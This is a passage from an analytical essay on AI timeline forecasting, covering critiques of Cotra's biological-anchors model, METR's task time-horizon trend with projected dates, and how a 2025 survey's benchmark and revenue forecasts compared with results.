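Alexander's figures mostly agree with Epoch AI's. His threefold rate of algorithmic progress is the one Epoch AI used in 2025 to calculate its limit on the length of training runs. His 3.6-fold yearly growth in computing is lower than the fivefold growth Epoch AI now reports for the largest language models, so the forecast was somewhat further off on computing than his comparison suggests. The two growth figures may differ because Crox also used projections of what companies plan to do over the next few years.

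The threefold figure is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. With Crox's growth in computing, that interval alone spreads the crossing date from the end of 2029 to early 2035. Algorithms now account for almost half of the growth in effective computing on a logarithmic scale, but their record is much shorter and noisier than that of hardware prices.

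All the later rows also assume that computing keeps growing at a boom-time rate. A crossing in 2032 at Crox's rates would take a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI predicted in 2024 would probably be feasible by 2030. If the boom ended in 2028, most dates in the table would be several years too early.

Cotra let readers change her assumptions, but she treated the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, now head of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident, and that algorithms would probably improve faster than she assumed. The blogger nostalgebraist had already complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two parameters, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. He thought the crucial parameter was Moore's law, and mentioned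 algorithms almost as an aside. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Was the requirement knowable?

New data can correct a growth rate, but there is no similar way to check the twelve orders of magnitude. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* that this figure was meaningless, because how much computing a task takes depends on the method, and nobody knew the method. In his view, evolution, a growing child and a programmer search for intelligence in such different ways that the computing one uses can't be used to estimate what another will need.

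He imagined Moravec making the same kind of argument in 1988, with different biological numbers and an earlier date, to show how much freedom the forecaster has. He also expected researchers to find new methods before 2050 that would make the calculation irrelevant, because if the existing approach was going to take thirty years, people would have that long to look for a better one.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly to set bounds. He argued that if a brute-force method that is likely to work becomes affordable this century, transformative AI will probably arrive this century, and a cleverer method would only bring it sooner. This is a good defense of the report as evidence that transformative AI isn't very far away, but not of its median date, which is what most readers remembered.

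Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, used the same trends without the biological comparisons. He asked what researchers could build with twelve orders of magnitude more computing than in 2020, and described several systems that he thought would probably be enough. His threshold was also a judgment, but it was based on specific systems, so a critic could say which would fail and why.

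On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting a date before 2050, but not for his reasoning. By 2026 no new method had replaced large neural networks, and progress had kept following the growth in effective computing. Alexander also finds that dropping the stranger anchors and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out.

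A critic replied to Alexander in 2026 that such cancellation is not reassuring. Averaging reduces error when several reasonable methods measure the same thing. For example, if a calculation multiplies five factors, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But if one factor is unrelated to the truth, the answer will be too. The critic's evidence was the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for nearly all the computation. Worm neurons had little to do with how human intelligence evolved, the critic argued, so a procedure that includes them may be unreliable elsewhere too.

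The critic also argued that something fundamental had changed. Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more computing each time a model runs (test-time compute). OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used only a few times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Training compute, which Cotra was forecasting, was no longer the only thing that mattered. Alexander regards this as a small kink compared with twelve orders of magnitude. One argument for his view is that developers pay for long reasoning every time someone uses the model, so they can't scale it up nearly as far as training.

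The critic is right about the procedure, though the estimate based on worms received only a tenth of the weight. The claim that Yudkowsky's forecast was better is harder to judge, because he declined to publish a probability distribution. Alexander is also somewhat reassured that the corrected model gives 2030, which matches current opinion. This match is weak support for a requirement of 10³⁵ operations, since many current forecasters have adapted Cotra's model and should get similar dates from it.

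So far, events have tested only the bottom of her range, because training runs have not reached the anchors to which she gave most of the weight. Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplied by five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods, or 100,000 times the lifetime figure. Using as much computing as a human does while growing up was therefore not enough for AI to reach the milestone she was forecasting.

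### METR's time horizons

Many forecasters have stopped trying to convert computing into intelligence and extrapolate what AI systems can do. The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has each model attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

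where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work in human terms and not how long the model runs, which may be only a few minutes.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time.

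In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it can't reliably measure longer ones with its existing tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate depends on the few longest ones. Making longer tasks is slow and expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each. Forecasters therefore could no longer rely on this measurement just when the choice between doubling times began to matter most.

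To get a date from this trend, a forecaster still has to say what horizon is long enough. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the dates are:

| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | July 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |

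The table covers three and a half years, compared with decades for Bio Anchors. The trend is fast and the starting point is recent, so a fiftyfold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by only 1.4 to three years.

But the range is narrow only if the threshold is somewhere in the table. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, the forecasting group Kokotajlo now leads, guesses AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. That guess is for real work, and the equivalent horizon on METR's tasks may be quite different. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while an employee's month of work usually involves changing goals and other people. If no horizon on METR's tasks is enough for that kind of work, the threshold isn't in the table.

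Alexander also uses METR's results to rule out the short-horizon version of Cotra's network, arguing that models can already do tasks lasting seconds and aren't yet transformative. This confuses Cotra's horizon, the delay before feedback during training, with METR's, the length of task a finished model can do. A model trained mostly by predicting the next word, with immediate feedback, can now do several hours' worth of programming. If anything, that suggests long tasks may not require training with a long horizon, which would favor the anchors that require less compute.

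Extrapolating capability avoids modelling hardware, spending and algorithms separately, but the trend still depends on them. Horizons grew while training compute was growing fivefold a year. If shortages of memory or money slow that growth, horizons may grow more slowly too, and a forecaster couldn't predict the slowdown from past horizons.

### Forecasts of progress in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict AI results for the end of the year, and Epoch AI analyzed their answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all those surveyed expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

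| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
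| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. On Cybench, some forecasters reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend, much as Hyatt did with chess in 1993. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

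The forecasters were too optimistic on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the highest achievable score may have been lower than they realized. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems are about 16% of the whole set, so a model that hadn't seen the answers in training would have struggled to score much above 84%. The forecast of 88% was probably out of reach however good the model was.

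The median forecast for revenue was only about half the actual figure, even though the forecasters expected unusually fast progress in AI. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure, when the companies' combined revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

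Forecasters were less successful with dangerous capabilities. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects were harder to forecast partly because there was less good data to extrapolate.

A detailed scenario can also predict progress too early. AI 2027, published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. By early 2026, the quantities it predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

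Accuracy over a single year doesn't show whose long-range dates to trust. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Cotra came third out of 421, five years after publishing a median date in the 2050s. Some forecasters with distant dates also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but disagree with those who give earlier dates about how well those scores predict AI's ability to replace human workers.
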